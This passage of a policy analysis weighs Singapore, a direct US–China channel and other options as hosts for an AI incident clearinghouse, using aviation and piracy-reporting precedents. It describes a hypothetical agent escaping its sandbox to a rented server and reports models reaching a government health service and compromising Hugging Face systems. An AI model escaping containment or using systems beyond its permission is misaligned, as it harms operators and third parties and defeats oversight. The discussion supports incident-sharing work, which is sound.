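# Choosing a host for a US–China AI safety clearinghouse: Singapore, Switzerland or an international organization

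## What a safety clearinghouse would do and why its host matters

A safety clearinghouse is a standing body that receives safety information from several parties, checks and edits it, and passes it on under agreed rules. American aviation has had one since 1976. An AI version for the United States and China would take reports from frontier labs, the companies and institutes that build the most capable AI models, and give labs in the other country a usable account of what went wrong. No such body exists. Its founders would have to decide early where to locate it, because the location largely determines whose courts, police and ministers have power over it.

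The aviation case began with the crash of TWA Flight 514 in December 1974. That October, a United Airlines crew had been in a much less serious incident that foreshadowed the crash, but nobody outside the company heard about it. Sixteen months after the crash, NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the two events together in its history of the system.

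AI labs disclose more than that airline did. Anthropic and OpenAI both said in July 2026 that some of their models had acted on their own, and in September OpenAI disclosed six reports of worrying behaviour, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). But each company chose what to publish, and hackers as well as other labs can read anything it publishes. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, pointed out in October 2026 that users of these models also run into near misses that may not trigger any existing duty to report.

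Sharing more safety information has broad support, at least in principle. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by scientists from several regions, holds that all nations and companies have an interest in sharing certain safety information even with competitors, and cites Boeing and Airbus as rivals that already do. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), another agenda for the field, ranks sharing information and incidents second in importance but sixth in cost-effectiveness.

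NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May 2026 workshop, reserves "incident reporting" for formal notices to a government authority and uses "information sharing" for the continuous exchange among developers, researchers and governments. A clearinghouse handles information sharing. From here on, though, "incident report" means a structured account of an AI failure, misuse or near miss that a lab sends to the clearinghouse and need not send to a regulator.

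### One report from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, an American lab is testing an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself with software tools, in an isolated computer environment. The agent finds a flaw in the program that isolates the environment, reaches the open internet and runs on a rented server for forty minutes before an engineer notices. No one outside the lab is harmed. A Chinese lab confines its own agents with the same freely available program. It needs to know that agents can escape from the program and what an escape looks like in the logs, but not the model's name, its size, how the American lab trained it or which test set the agent off.

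This escape would probably not count as an emergency. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (2026) defines an AI incident as an event that endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. An escape that lasted forty minutes and did no harm falls short of that. The Chinese lab would still want to know about it, but the news might never go through the alert channel, the line for serious warnings that Washington and Beijing agreed on in 2026.

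Once the American lab has filled in the clearinghouse's form and attached the logs, the clearinghouse can follow the ASRS fairly closely. At the ASRS, two analysts screen every report within five working days. If they spot a current hazard, they send an alert without identifying details to whoever has the authority to fix it. By the end of 2023, the system had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. The ASRS can't order repairs, so it relies on people to act on what they read. For example, a 2023 alert led Los Angeles airport to promise a bigger, better-placed painted X on a confusing stretch of pavement.

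In the invented case, the clearinghouse's staff might send a two-line alert that a widely used isolation program lets agents reach the internet, with the setting to switch off. Even an alert this short is risky, because until the program's maintainers publish a fix, anyone who reads it also learns where the American lab's own defences are weak. The staff would have to warn the maintainers first and agree with them on when to send the alert.

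The fuller report takes longer. An ASRS analyst may phone the pilot to clarify a point, then codes the event and removes the name, address and date stamp. Anonymity is easier in aviation, because each report is one of many, with an average of 8,841 arriving each month in 2023. Only a handful of American labs could have had this escape, so removing the lab's name would hide little, and the editors would also have to blur the date, the test and the agent's skill. Each change would make the report less useful to the Chinese lab. Its engineers could do nothing with "An agent got out", but from the full log they could tell how capable the American model is. Deciding how much detail to keep would take people who know frontier AI well, much as the ASRS employs experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics.

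The clearinghouse would also have to decide what to do with the original report. The ASRS returns the identifying strip to the reporter as proof of submission and destroys the rest, on paper and on disk. A clearinghouse could do the same, but if the Chinese lab wrote back a month later that it could not reproduce the flaw, or suspected that the report was a plant, there would be no original left to check. Keeping the originals would solve this but create an archive of the worst failures of both countries' labs, which intelligence services would want to read. A compromise is to leave the original with the American lab and keep only the edited version and a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the original that would expose any later change to it.

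No host can copy the aviation model's protection from penalties. A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension if the violation involved no crime or accident and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years. The FAA can promise this because it imposes those penalties. American and Chinese labs mostly fear penalties and lawsuits in their own countries, so only their own governments could offer them the same protection.

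### What a leak would cost

How much protection a report needs depends on what it contains. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) proposes a rule for sorting information held by AI safety institutes (AISIs), the government bodies that test advanced models. For any item worth sharing, an institute would check whether it contains sensitive or proprietary material, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security. If the answer to both is no, the item is a "No Brainer" and institutes should share it by default. If the answer is unclear, the item falls in a "Gray Area" and institutes should decide case by case. If the answer is clearly yes, the item is "High Trust" information, which an institute should withhold or share only with particular allies.

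Definitions of an AI incident and standards for evaluation fall in the lowest tier. Detailed evaluation methods fall in the middle tier, because instructions for finding a dangerous ability also show how to use it. The top tier holds model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), pre-release test results, and detailed reports of cyber incidents at frontier labs. Thurnherr says institutes might still share less detailed versions of those reports. She does not discuss urgent alerts, so the first row below applies her two questions to them. The second row builds on her remark about less detailed reports.

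| What a lab might share | In the invented case | Harm from a leak | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent alert | "This isolation program leaks; switch off this setting" | Small once a fix is out | No Brainer |
| Anonymised incident report | How the escape unfolded and its traces in the logs | Readers may guess the lab and the model's skill | Gray Area |
| Evaluation methods | The test that set the agent off | Others can draw out the same dangerous behaviour | Gray Area |
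| Sensitive test results | The unreleased model's hacking scores | Rivals learn what is coming and where to aim | High Trust |

Thurnherr had in mind a network of institutes that did not include China, so a clearinghouse that shares information with a rival should treat each item as more sensitive than her table does. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes rivals' fears that joint safety work will advance dangerous capabilities for everyone, help the other side catch up, expose secrets, or create an opening for sabotage. The paper also cites an encouraging precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of the locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons,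 and a good alert can likewise be explained without revealing anything about the systems it concerns.

To write a harmless two-line alert, the staff must first open a file that names the lab and describes the model's behaviour and a working route out of its test environment. The choice of host matters mostly because the clearinghouse will receive this most sensitive tier of information and hold it, if only for a few days, even if it only ever sends out the least sensitive tier.

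### Four things "host" can mean

People who ask which country should host a clearinghouse are usually asking several questions at once, because "host" can mean four things. The venue is where labs and officials meet to agree on the form and the rules. The seat is where the body legally exists. If the Chinese lab lost a week's work because of a mistaken alert, it would probably first seek compensation in the courts there. The operator is the organization whose employees open the American lab's file. The data location is where the servers are kept and where police with a warrant could get access to them.

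The distinctions hardly matter for the ASRS, since everything about it is American, but the choice of operator still made the system workable. The FAA funds it but asked NASA to run it because the FAA recognized that pilots would not trust a confidential scheme run by the agency that punishes them, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* (2025) from AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots. NASA receives the reports, removes the identities and does the analysis as an independent third party.

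The United States and China could put each of the four roles in a different place. A clearinghouse might hold its meetings in Geneva, have its seat in Singapore, take its staff from a group of universities and leave all original files on the labs' own machines. That mix may be a bad one, but the two governments don't have to choose either Singapore or Switzerland for all four roles, and a country can suit one role without suiting the others.

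### Good venues and good custodians

Singapore and Switzerland entered the discussion as venues for meetings. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, explains how to run meetings about AI safety between experts who do not speak for their governments. It advises organizers to consider access, comfort and relative neutrality when choosing a location, and gives Singapore and Switzerland as examples because each has "fairly good relations with both the US and China".

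Guest and colleagues worried that dialogues might spread know-how about building more powerful AI. They recommended setting guidelines against sharing technical specifics, choosing participants likely to follow them, and focusing on concepts. This is sound advice for meetings, but a clearinghouse cannot follow it because its work depends on technical specifics. Unlike a meeting venue, it would also keep files from the labs, including American ones, which a court could order it to hand over.

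Good relations with both powers can even become a weakness, because the host has a great deal to lose with each, in trade and perhaps in security. If one of them privately asked to see the other's reports, the kind of request a conference host rarely faces, refusing would put those interests at risk.

Nobody appears to have gone further since 2023 and proposed a seat for a US–China clearinghouse. The closest later proposal is Wong's. At a leaders' meeting on 28 October 2026, he suggested an international pilot, modelled on aviation, in which willing countries would agree on common categories of incident and explore ways to exchange the information securely. In AsiaOne's account he named no host, and the pilot is not specifically for the United States and China. IAPS researchers have written about those two countries, but they want the governments to deal with each other directly. Elmgren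 and Koh would house their notification channel in civilian agencies on each side, and *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren, 2026) proposes a standing dialogue between officials that would include routine information sharing. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a group of Chinese and Western researchers, addresses the related problem of how each country could verify the other's safety commitments. It concludes that practical arrangements acceptable to both sides still need research and testing. The case for any particular host of a clearinghouse therefore rests on the candidate's record and on plans for other bodies.

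### Three tests for a host

**Standing with both governments.** Washington and Beijing must each be willing to let their labs send reports to the clearinghouse and act on the reports they receive, even when relations are bad. It matters more that both governments accept the host equally than that either likes it. If American officials trusted the host and Chinese officials had doubts, American labs would send reports but get few Chinese ones back, and they would soon stop reporting. The best evidence is each government's record with the candidate, including which agreements it signed, whom it sent to meetings and when it stayed away.

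A host state can interfere with a clearinghouse without reading its files. It can refuse visas to Chinese or American analysts, cut the budget, rewrite the law under which the body exists, or pressure the director. If its ministers heard a rumour of the escaped agent, they might also want a briefing before the Chinese lab got its alert, and the host agreement would need to settle whether they could insist on one. With an international organization, these powers are divided between the member states, which control the budget, and the country where the offices are, which controls the territory.

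**Protection of held data.** This test covers the court orders, search warrants and demands under intelligence laws that an outsider could use to obtain the American lab's original report against the clearinghouse's will, whether in the host state or wherever the servers are. The main defence is immunity, a legal shield that a state can grant to a body on its soil. Early deletion is a simpler one. Neither stops hackers, but protection against them depends more on the operator than on the country. If an investor sued the American lab over the escape and asked a judge in the host state for the file, the clearinghouse would need the legal power to refuse.

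## The case for a direct government channel with no host

The American and Chinese governments could avoid choosing a host by warning each other directly. No third country's ministers or courts would have power over the reports. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up the alert channel, which would work this way.

A direct line also lets a government state its own intentions, which no intermediary can do with the same authority. In June 2026 a model that OpenAI was training and testing got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. If the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have seen an intrusion from the United States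 and might have had only hours to decide whether it was an attack. A clearinghouse could have described the fault to them, but only the American government could have credibly told them that it had not ordered the intrusion.

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, made a similar argument to Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. He said that named contacts, emergency procedures and agreed categories of incident would help the two sides establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. In his view, both sides need only recognize that they are vulnerable, and don't have to trust each other first.

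### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026, and their governments described the result differently. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI on 19 May. Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, but Washington had issued no matching statement when Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* appeared that summer.

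On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, the vice-premier who runs China's economic policy, in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry called the New York talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations.

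Trump and Xi held a three-day summit in Washington around 25 September, and on the 26th both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Bessent had made the proposal public six days earlier. Negotiating a headquarters agreement with a host state would almost certainly have taken longer.

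Since then the two governments have said little about the details. On 8 October a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* reported that the spokeswoman, Mao Ning, suggested asking the responsible authorities. On 10 November Bessent said in a New York speech that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. Reuters' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes noted, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify, or what anyone should do after an alert.

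The Shenzhen meeting did not settle those questions, at least in public. On 19 November Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but the official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention the channel. The main AI result Bessent reported from the trip was an agreement that humans should be involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

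It is unclear whether the round of AI talks planned for November took place. A caption in Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (24 November 2026) still described the next dialogue as set for that month, and neither government appears to have reported a separate meeting. Officials may count the Shenzhen meeting as that round. Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The unfinished business for Miami is mostly trade: tariff cuts, and a truce that, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expires on 10 January 2027. Neither side seems to have announced anything on AI for that meeting.

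### Why two parties

The most detailed plan for such a line predates the September agreement. Elmgren and Koh published it as provisional recommendations for IAPS after the Beijing summit, when no dedicated AI channel existed. They want only two parties because the United States and China lead in frontier AI, and because a small group is easier to coordinate and has fewer competing political agendas. Both reasons also count against a neutral host, which they don't discuss. A host would bring its own interests, and the two governments would have to negotiate with it before they could exchange anything.

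A two-party channel may also be all that current politics allows. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump used the Shenzhen gathering to oppose global AI rules. China would rather give the main role to the United Nations. But when a reporter suggested in September that the new mechanism looked more like the American approach than the Chinese one, the Foreign Ministry restated its preference and said it was still willing to talk to Washington through the AI dialogue, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

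Elmgren and Koh would limit the channel to technical facts about malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties, misuse by non-state actors and accidental cross-border effects. Hostile acts by either state would be handled elsewhere, and the two governments would not use the channel to argue over blame or trade intelligence. Participation would be voluntary, with no enforceable commitments.

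The State Department could lead on the American side, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with frontier labs. The State Department already hosts the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, so it has some of the necessary infrastructure. Its counterpart would be China's Foreign Ministry, working with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's lead AI regulator. CAC could also lead, which would put the channel closer to people who understand the models. All four are civilian bodies, and Elmgren and Koh think a political quarrel would be more likely to disrupt a channel between militaries.

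Americans may worry that China would demand something in return for joining, as it has with earlier bilateral arrangements. The paper argues that neither side can use its participation as leverage if both fear the same accidents about equally, and it cites signs that this shared fear is emerging. Washington became more interested in oversight after Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding software flaws. Xi has spoken of "technological loss of control", and China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. A later event weakly supports the argument. The United States tightened restrictions on AI chips three days before Shenzhen, and Xi still called there for coordination on AI safety.

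MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, propose frequent meetings, more modest than a negotiation, where technical experts from both governments would compare how they test models and reduce risks. Neither side would make its own precautions conditional on the other's, and export controls would stay off the agenda. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, also favours a narrow conversation between the two countries, but as the foundation for a wider one.

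The case for a direct channel is strong on the three tests for a host. Both governments have accepted the channel, no third government has power over it, and each side decides what leaves its own files. But once either side sends information, the other can keep it and pass it to any agency it likes.

### Whether anyone would answer

The two countries already have emergency lines, but their record is poor. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan Island in 2001. The Defense Telephone Link, a separate line between the two militaries, needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call. China left it unused when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, and again during the dispute over a Chinese balloon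 in 2023. Elmgren and Koh cite these cases as reasons to build something better.

Two days' notice is far too long if an AI agent is copying itself across networks, but a new line could drop the notice period. The silences are harder to fix because they all came during political crises, and some serious AI incidents will cause one. A neutral host would not solve this either, since nobody in Geneva or Singapore could have made Beijing answer the phone in 2001. At most, a clearinghouse could keep receiving reports from labs while the governments weren't speaking, provided neither ordered its labs to stop.

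Elmgren and Koh's remedy is for the two ends to exchange technical information regularly when nothing is wrong, so that in an emergency the staff already know their counterparts and the forms. A call on a line reserved for crises is itself a political event, but a routine notice about a software flaw probably isn't, so a junior official could answer it without asking a minister.

Regular meetings would help with unfamiliarity and delay, but they would help much less if leaders ordered officials to stop talking. China cancelled several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, and regular meetings are easy to cancel because nobody is in immediate danger. The remedy therefore depends heavily on governments being less tempted to cut civilian technical contacts than military ones, and there is little evidence on whether they are.

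The one earlier civilian attempt at a direct channel, an AI dialogue that American and Chinese officials began in Geneva in May 2024, did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Singer says, as do MacCarthy and Schonander, that the Americans brought technical experts while the Chinese brought foreign-policy officials. According to Singer, those officials wanted export controls lifted. Asia Society blames generalists on both sides. Either way, a lasting channel needs people who can understand an incident report and have the authority to act on it.

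Asia Society doubts that either government has put such people in one place. CAISI knows the models best but cannot give labs orders. Its new director lost the job after four days in April 2026, and in June officials reportedly told the center to pause publishing its model evaluations. China has many agencies with a stake in AI but none with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks.

The channel that now exists on paper also seems to be developing in a different place from where Elmgren and Koh would put it. Bessent is its main public advocate in Washington, and China's Commerce Ministry describes the first AI talks as part of the trade consultations. This helps because the two sides meet often on trade and both presidents pay attention to it, but it also leaves the AI talks exposed if the trade truce collapses. With only one publicly confirmed round of talks since May, the channel is still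 far from routine use.

### What a direct line leaves out

Private companies have no announced role in the channel. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, told Lim and Kok that this was a missing element. He thought the mechanism was easily achievable but doubted whether the two governments would use it effectively. Singer wants American officials to work closely with developers, partly so that the officials don't accidentally reveal trade secrets. Labs could advise their own government in this way without contacting labs in the other country.

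If the American lab whose agent escaped for forty minutes had only a direct government channel, it would first have to tell its own government, probably through CAISI. Elmgren and Koh concede that incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries. The lab also has reason to keep quiet. On 12 June 2026 the US government sent Anthropic an export-control order restricting foreign access to two of its models, and Anthropic withdrew the one it had released to the public. A company that saw this may hesitate to volunteer evidence that its own model escaped.

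If the lab does report, the State Department has to decide whether a harmless escape is worth a diplomatic message. Then the Foreign Ministry or CAC has to decide whether to pass it on, and to which Chinese labs. An official at any stage could stop the report or remove the one setting that an engineer needs. Routine exchanges would let some minor incidents through, and MacCarthy and Schonander's expert meetings might handle general lessons quite well, but the two governments would still decide which labs heard about them.

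The channel could offer little anonymity. CAISI could delete the lab's name before sending a report to Beijing, but the US government would already know it, and the recipients would know that the report came from one of a handful of American labs. A clearinghouse that pooled reports from both countries could also leave out the lab's nationality and, if its rules allowed, keep the lab's name from both governments.

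Reports would also be hard to verify through a direct channel. If Chinese engineers doubted a report, their government could ask Washington for the logs, but Washington could refuse or send an edited copy. No independent party could confirm that the copy matched the original, or examine the original and report only whether it supported the claim. The engineers would also have to send their questions back through the same ministries, while a clearinghouse analyst could put them to the American lab the same day without telling either lab who the other was.

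## The case for Singapore

A clearinghouse that can keep a lab's name from both governments must be based outside both countries, and Singapore is a natural candidate. Its government does not appear to have offered to host one, and nobody else has proposed it outright, so the case here draws on a minister's speech, an academic paper and the record of several bodies in Singapore. The case is roughly that Singapore deals with both Washington and Beijing, does not plan to compete with them in building the most advanced AI, and already brings together many of the people a clearinghouse would need.

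### A broker outside the race

A Singaporean minister came close to making this case on 24 September 2026, two days before the United States and China announced their alert channel. Tan Kiat How, senior minister of state for digital development and information, was opening a forum run by Business China, a non-profit that promotes Singapore's ties with China. *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026) reports that he called for communication channels that stay open "even when competition is intense" and for agreements on incident reporting so that countries could learn from serious failures. One such failure had already occurred when an OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, an AI platform.

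Tan also said that Singapore should become exceptionally good at turning AI capability into economic and social value instead of trying to accumulate capacity. This would help it as a custodian, because a host with its own frontier lab could use the American lab's file to benefit that lab, and both sides would suspect it of doing so. Singapore has less reason to look at the file. But a speech does not bind later governments, and a country that wants to be very good at using AI still has some interest in knowing which models fail and how.

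Tan compared this ambition with Singapore's rise as a financial centre. The country never had the largest domestic market, but foreign companies, investors and banks could operate there with confidence. He was talking about where companies would test and sell AI products, but the same reasoning extends fairly easily to a clearinghouse, which also depends on outsiders trusting the host's rules more than they trust each other.

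Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, makes the more theoretical argument that a third country can gain influence if the United States and China both trust its procedures, because they cannot credibly verify each other's AI capabilities or commitments. Even developers cannot fully explain how their models work, so outsiders rely on audits, certificates and disclosure procedures. Tran uses the term "selective alignment" for Singapore's approach of working with several powers on individual tasks without taking sides. South Korea has less freedom to do this because its chip industry depends on both powers and would be expensive to reorient. Singapore's strengths are in data rules, cybersecurity and AI standards, where partnerships are easier to reverse.

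That last advantage is Singapore's, though, and a lab might see it as a drawback, because anyone who leaves a sensitive file with a custodian wants the custodian to find it hard to change sides. Tran's examples also mostly show Singapore writing frameworks that others adopt, such as its 2019 model framework for AI governance, and none involves holding confidential material for two rivals. Nor does Tran claim that a central position in a network translates directly into leverage.

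### AI Verify and the safety institute

Singapore's best-known AI governance project is AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit that organizations can use to check their AI systems. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government regulator, developed it in consultation with companies. IMDA's *Responsible AI boosts consumer trust and business growth in Singapore* (2024) describes the framework as aligned with ethics principles from the European Union, the OECD and Singapore itself.

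In June 2023 the government launched the AI Verify Foundation to enlist open-source developers worldwide in building testing tools, as Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023) reported. One of its stated aims is to provide a "neutral platform" for sharing ideas on testing and governing AI, which sounds close to what a clearinghouse needs. But AI Verify Foundation's *About the Foundation* also states that the not-for-profit foundation is a wholly owned subsidiary of IMDA.

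Seven premier members set the AI Verify Foundation's strategic direction, according to Rajah & Tann's *Singapore Launches the AI Verify Foundation* (2023). At the launch they were IMDA, five American companies (Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce) and Aicadium, the AI centre of the Singaporean state investor Temasek. No Chinese company was a premier member, but TechNode Global listed SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, among more than 60 general members, alongside Meta and Singapore Airlines.

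Even the AI Verify Foundation's premier members have limited power. Under its membership charter, premier and general members have only contractual rights and are not legally members of the company. A premier member such as Google can help choose which testing tools to build next, but it has no member's vote under company law. It is unclear how much of the foundation's money comes from IMDA.

The foundation works on shared tools and published practice, and its stated mission doesn't include receiving confidential reports. People who build tests for AI systems would be useful to a clearinghouse, because someone has to judge whether the American lab's account of the escape makes sense. But the foundation's legal form would be a poor fit. IMDA, a Singaporean agency, would own the body that held the lab's report, and Beijing would see American companies helping to steer it. Labs have less to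 fear from IMDA's penalties than American pilots had from the FAA's, but they would still worry about who could give IMDA orders.

One argument for having Singapore's AI safety institute operate the clearinghouse is that its staff are closer to the technical work than ministry officials are. The government gave the role of institute in 2024 to the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. But there is no public sign that the centre takes confidential incident reports from labs, and guarding an archive is a different job from running research. It has also had only a small part in the meetings Singapore is best known for. The 2025 contributor list names one person from the institute, Kwok Yan Lam, and the 2026 list identifies nobody as affiliated with it.

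### Two exchanges and two consensus documents

The main evidence that Singapore can gather the right people is the two International Scientific Exchanges on AI Safety held there. The first, on 26 April 2025, drew more than 100 participants from 11 countries. The second, on 18 and 19 May 2026, drew more than 100 from 13 countries and began three days after Trump and Xi finished their Beijing summit. Each meeting produced an edition of the Singapore Consensus.

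The first *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) began as a draft by a committee of eight academics, including two from Tsinghua University, who drew on the International AI Safety Report and other research agendas. The committee sent the draft to all the participants, who commented in writing and in person, and the organizers revised it several times until it reflected broad agreement. Contributors spoke for themselves, not for their employers.

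Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) updated the text in much the same way, with a larger steering committee of 14. Five of its members came from Chinese institutions, four from American ones and one from IMDA. IMDA also supplied four of the seven people in the secretariat. The other three worked for Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing, and the American Future of Life Institute. So a few Singaporean officials have now had practice getting American and Chinese experts to agree on wording, a small part of what a clearinghouse's editors would have to do.

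Both editions use the idea of "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that rivals can share with little disadvantage to themselves. The 2025 edition gives verification methods, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as examples. The 2026 edition adds shared infrastructure for incident reporting. It also lists shared incident reporting among the few needs that recur in every policy area it covers, from cyberattacks to child safety. It recommends that policymakers set up reporting infrastructure that would give researchers more evidence from frontier developers.

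This supports having a clearinghouse but gives almost no guidance on where to put one. Bengio and colleagues exclude AI policy research, so they do not discuss who would run the infrastructure, who could read the reports or which country's law would apply. They also limit the claim of mutual interest to matters outside "sensitive intellectual property". The claim would probably cover an edited alert about a leaky isolation program, but probably not the original logs of the escape.

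A companion report on AI agents comes a little closer to a clearinghouse's work. It compares leading developers' accounts of their safety practices with research and with official guidance from the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union, and draws out ten principles, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs. Competing companies contributed to a shared text about how to prevent failures like the invented one, but they shared only what they were willing to publish.

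#### Who came and who did not

In 2025 the contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but nobody from a large Chinese technology company. The Chinese participants came mainly from universities and research institutes. A year later the list included people from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, as well as Microsoft and the four companies from 2025. Singapore had thus brought together people from the companies on both sides whose reports a clearinghouse would want.

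It had less success with the American government. The 2026 list includes no US federal body, not even CAISI or the State Department, which Elmgren and Koh would put at the American end of a direct channel. The only American public body in the 2025 list is New York City's technology office. Staff from the British, Japanese and Korean AI institutes did contribute in 2026, as did people from the EU AI Office and India's technology ministry.

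No Chinese ministry appears in the 2026 list either, but two contributors came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. Beijing therefore had a modest official presence, unlike Washington. The American absence may only reflect a staffing problem or a general dislike of international AI meetings, and American companies came anyway. But a lab would need at least its government's tolerance to send the clearinghouse details of an escaped agent, and the exchanges provide no evidence that it would have it.

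### Twenty years of piracy reports

Singapore's closest working precedent for a clearinghouse is the Information Sharing Centre of ReCAAP, an agreement among governments to fight piracy and armed robbery against ships in Asia. The centre, which Singapore has hosted since November 2006, receives reports from many governments, analyses them and passes on warnings.

Suppose robbers board a tanker in the Singapore Strait. The crew or shipowner tells a national authority, and the report goes to that country's focal point, the office it chose to deal with the centre. The focal point files an incident report through the centre's online system and can add an "amplifying report" later, according to ReCAAP ISC's *ED Report 2025*.

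The centre rebuilt that system in 2025 and put the new version into service in January 2026. The centre's staff collate the reports and look for patterns. If they have reasonable grounds to expect an attack, they alert the member governments, which must promptly warn ships in the area. The staff also write unclassified reports for the shipping industry.

The founding treaty, the *Regional Cooperation Agreement on Combating Piracy and Armed Robbery against Ships* (2004), sets the rules. The most important one for a clearinghouse is that the centre may not release information from a member government without that government's prior consent. Members must also keep what the centre sends them confidential if the centre asks. A clearinghouse could copy both rules and give the right of consent to labs.

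Each member has one seat on a governing council that decides by consensus and chooses the executive director. Singapore therefore cannot appoint the director alone or outvote other members, so outsiders are in a much better position than they would be as members of the AI Verify Foundation. The treaty also makes the centre an international organization and entitles it to the immunities it needs to do its work, under an agreement with the host.

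Singapore does have financial power over the centre. No member has to pay a fixed share, and in the 2025 financial year Singapore gave about S$2.2 million of the S$2.9 million that members contributed, including a one-off sum for anniversary events. China gave about S$66,000 (ReCAAP ISC, *The 20th Governing Council Meeting of the ReCAAP Information Sharing Centre*, 2026). A centre that depends on its host for three quarters of its contributions would struggle if the host lost interest. The founders of a clearinghouse could avoid this by having the United States and China pay equal shares, though either could then leave it badly short of money by withholding its share.

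#### Whether both powers belong

China has belonged to ReCAAP from the start. Its representative became vice-chair of the council around 2018, according to the Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore's *New initiatives to strengthen ReCAAP ISC as a Centre of Excellence*. China also seconds staff to the centre. In September 2026, a Chinese coast guard official said Singapore and the centre were both keen to work with his service against piracy (Fan and Feng, 2026, *Asian coast guards call for closer co-op on fighting crime*).

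The United States joined ReCAAP, an information-sharing body in Singapore, in September 2014 and sent a Coast Guard rear admiral to its governing council, according to Marine Link's *U.S. Coast Guard admiral to serve on governing council* (2014). Both it and China were members for more than eleven years. On 7 January 2026, Trump ordered American agencies to withdraw as soon as possible from 66 organizations, including ReCAAP, according to the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026).

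It is not clear whether the United States has legally left. A member withdraws by sending Singapore a formal notice, which takes effect 180 days later. Notice given in January would have taken effect by the end of July, but in late November ReCAAP ISC's *About ReCAAP Information Sharing Centre* still included the United States among 22 members. The page had been updated since March, because it also includes Greece, which attended that month's council meeting as a non-member. Perhaps Washington never sent the notice. It seems to have stopped taking part, though, since no American representative attended the March meeting, while China's did.

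The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Withdraws From 66 UN Organizations, Including ReCAAP and UNCTAD* (2026) reports that the White House gave only broad reasons for the 66 withdrawals, such as waste and "globalist agendas". It does not suggest that ReCAAP's centre had leaked American information or that Singapore had favoured China. This is mildly reassuring about Singapore, but it also means that the United States can withdraw even when the host does its job well. ReCAAP can continue with its other members, but a US–China clearinghouse would have no purpose once either side left. Its founding agreement would have to settle what happened to the files during the notice period.

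#### How far the precedent stretches

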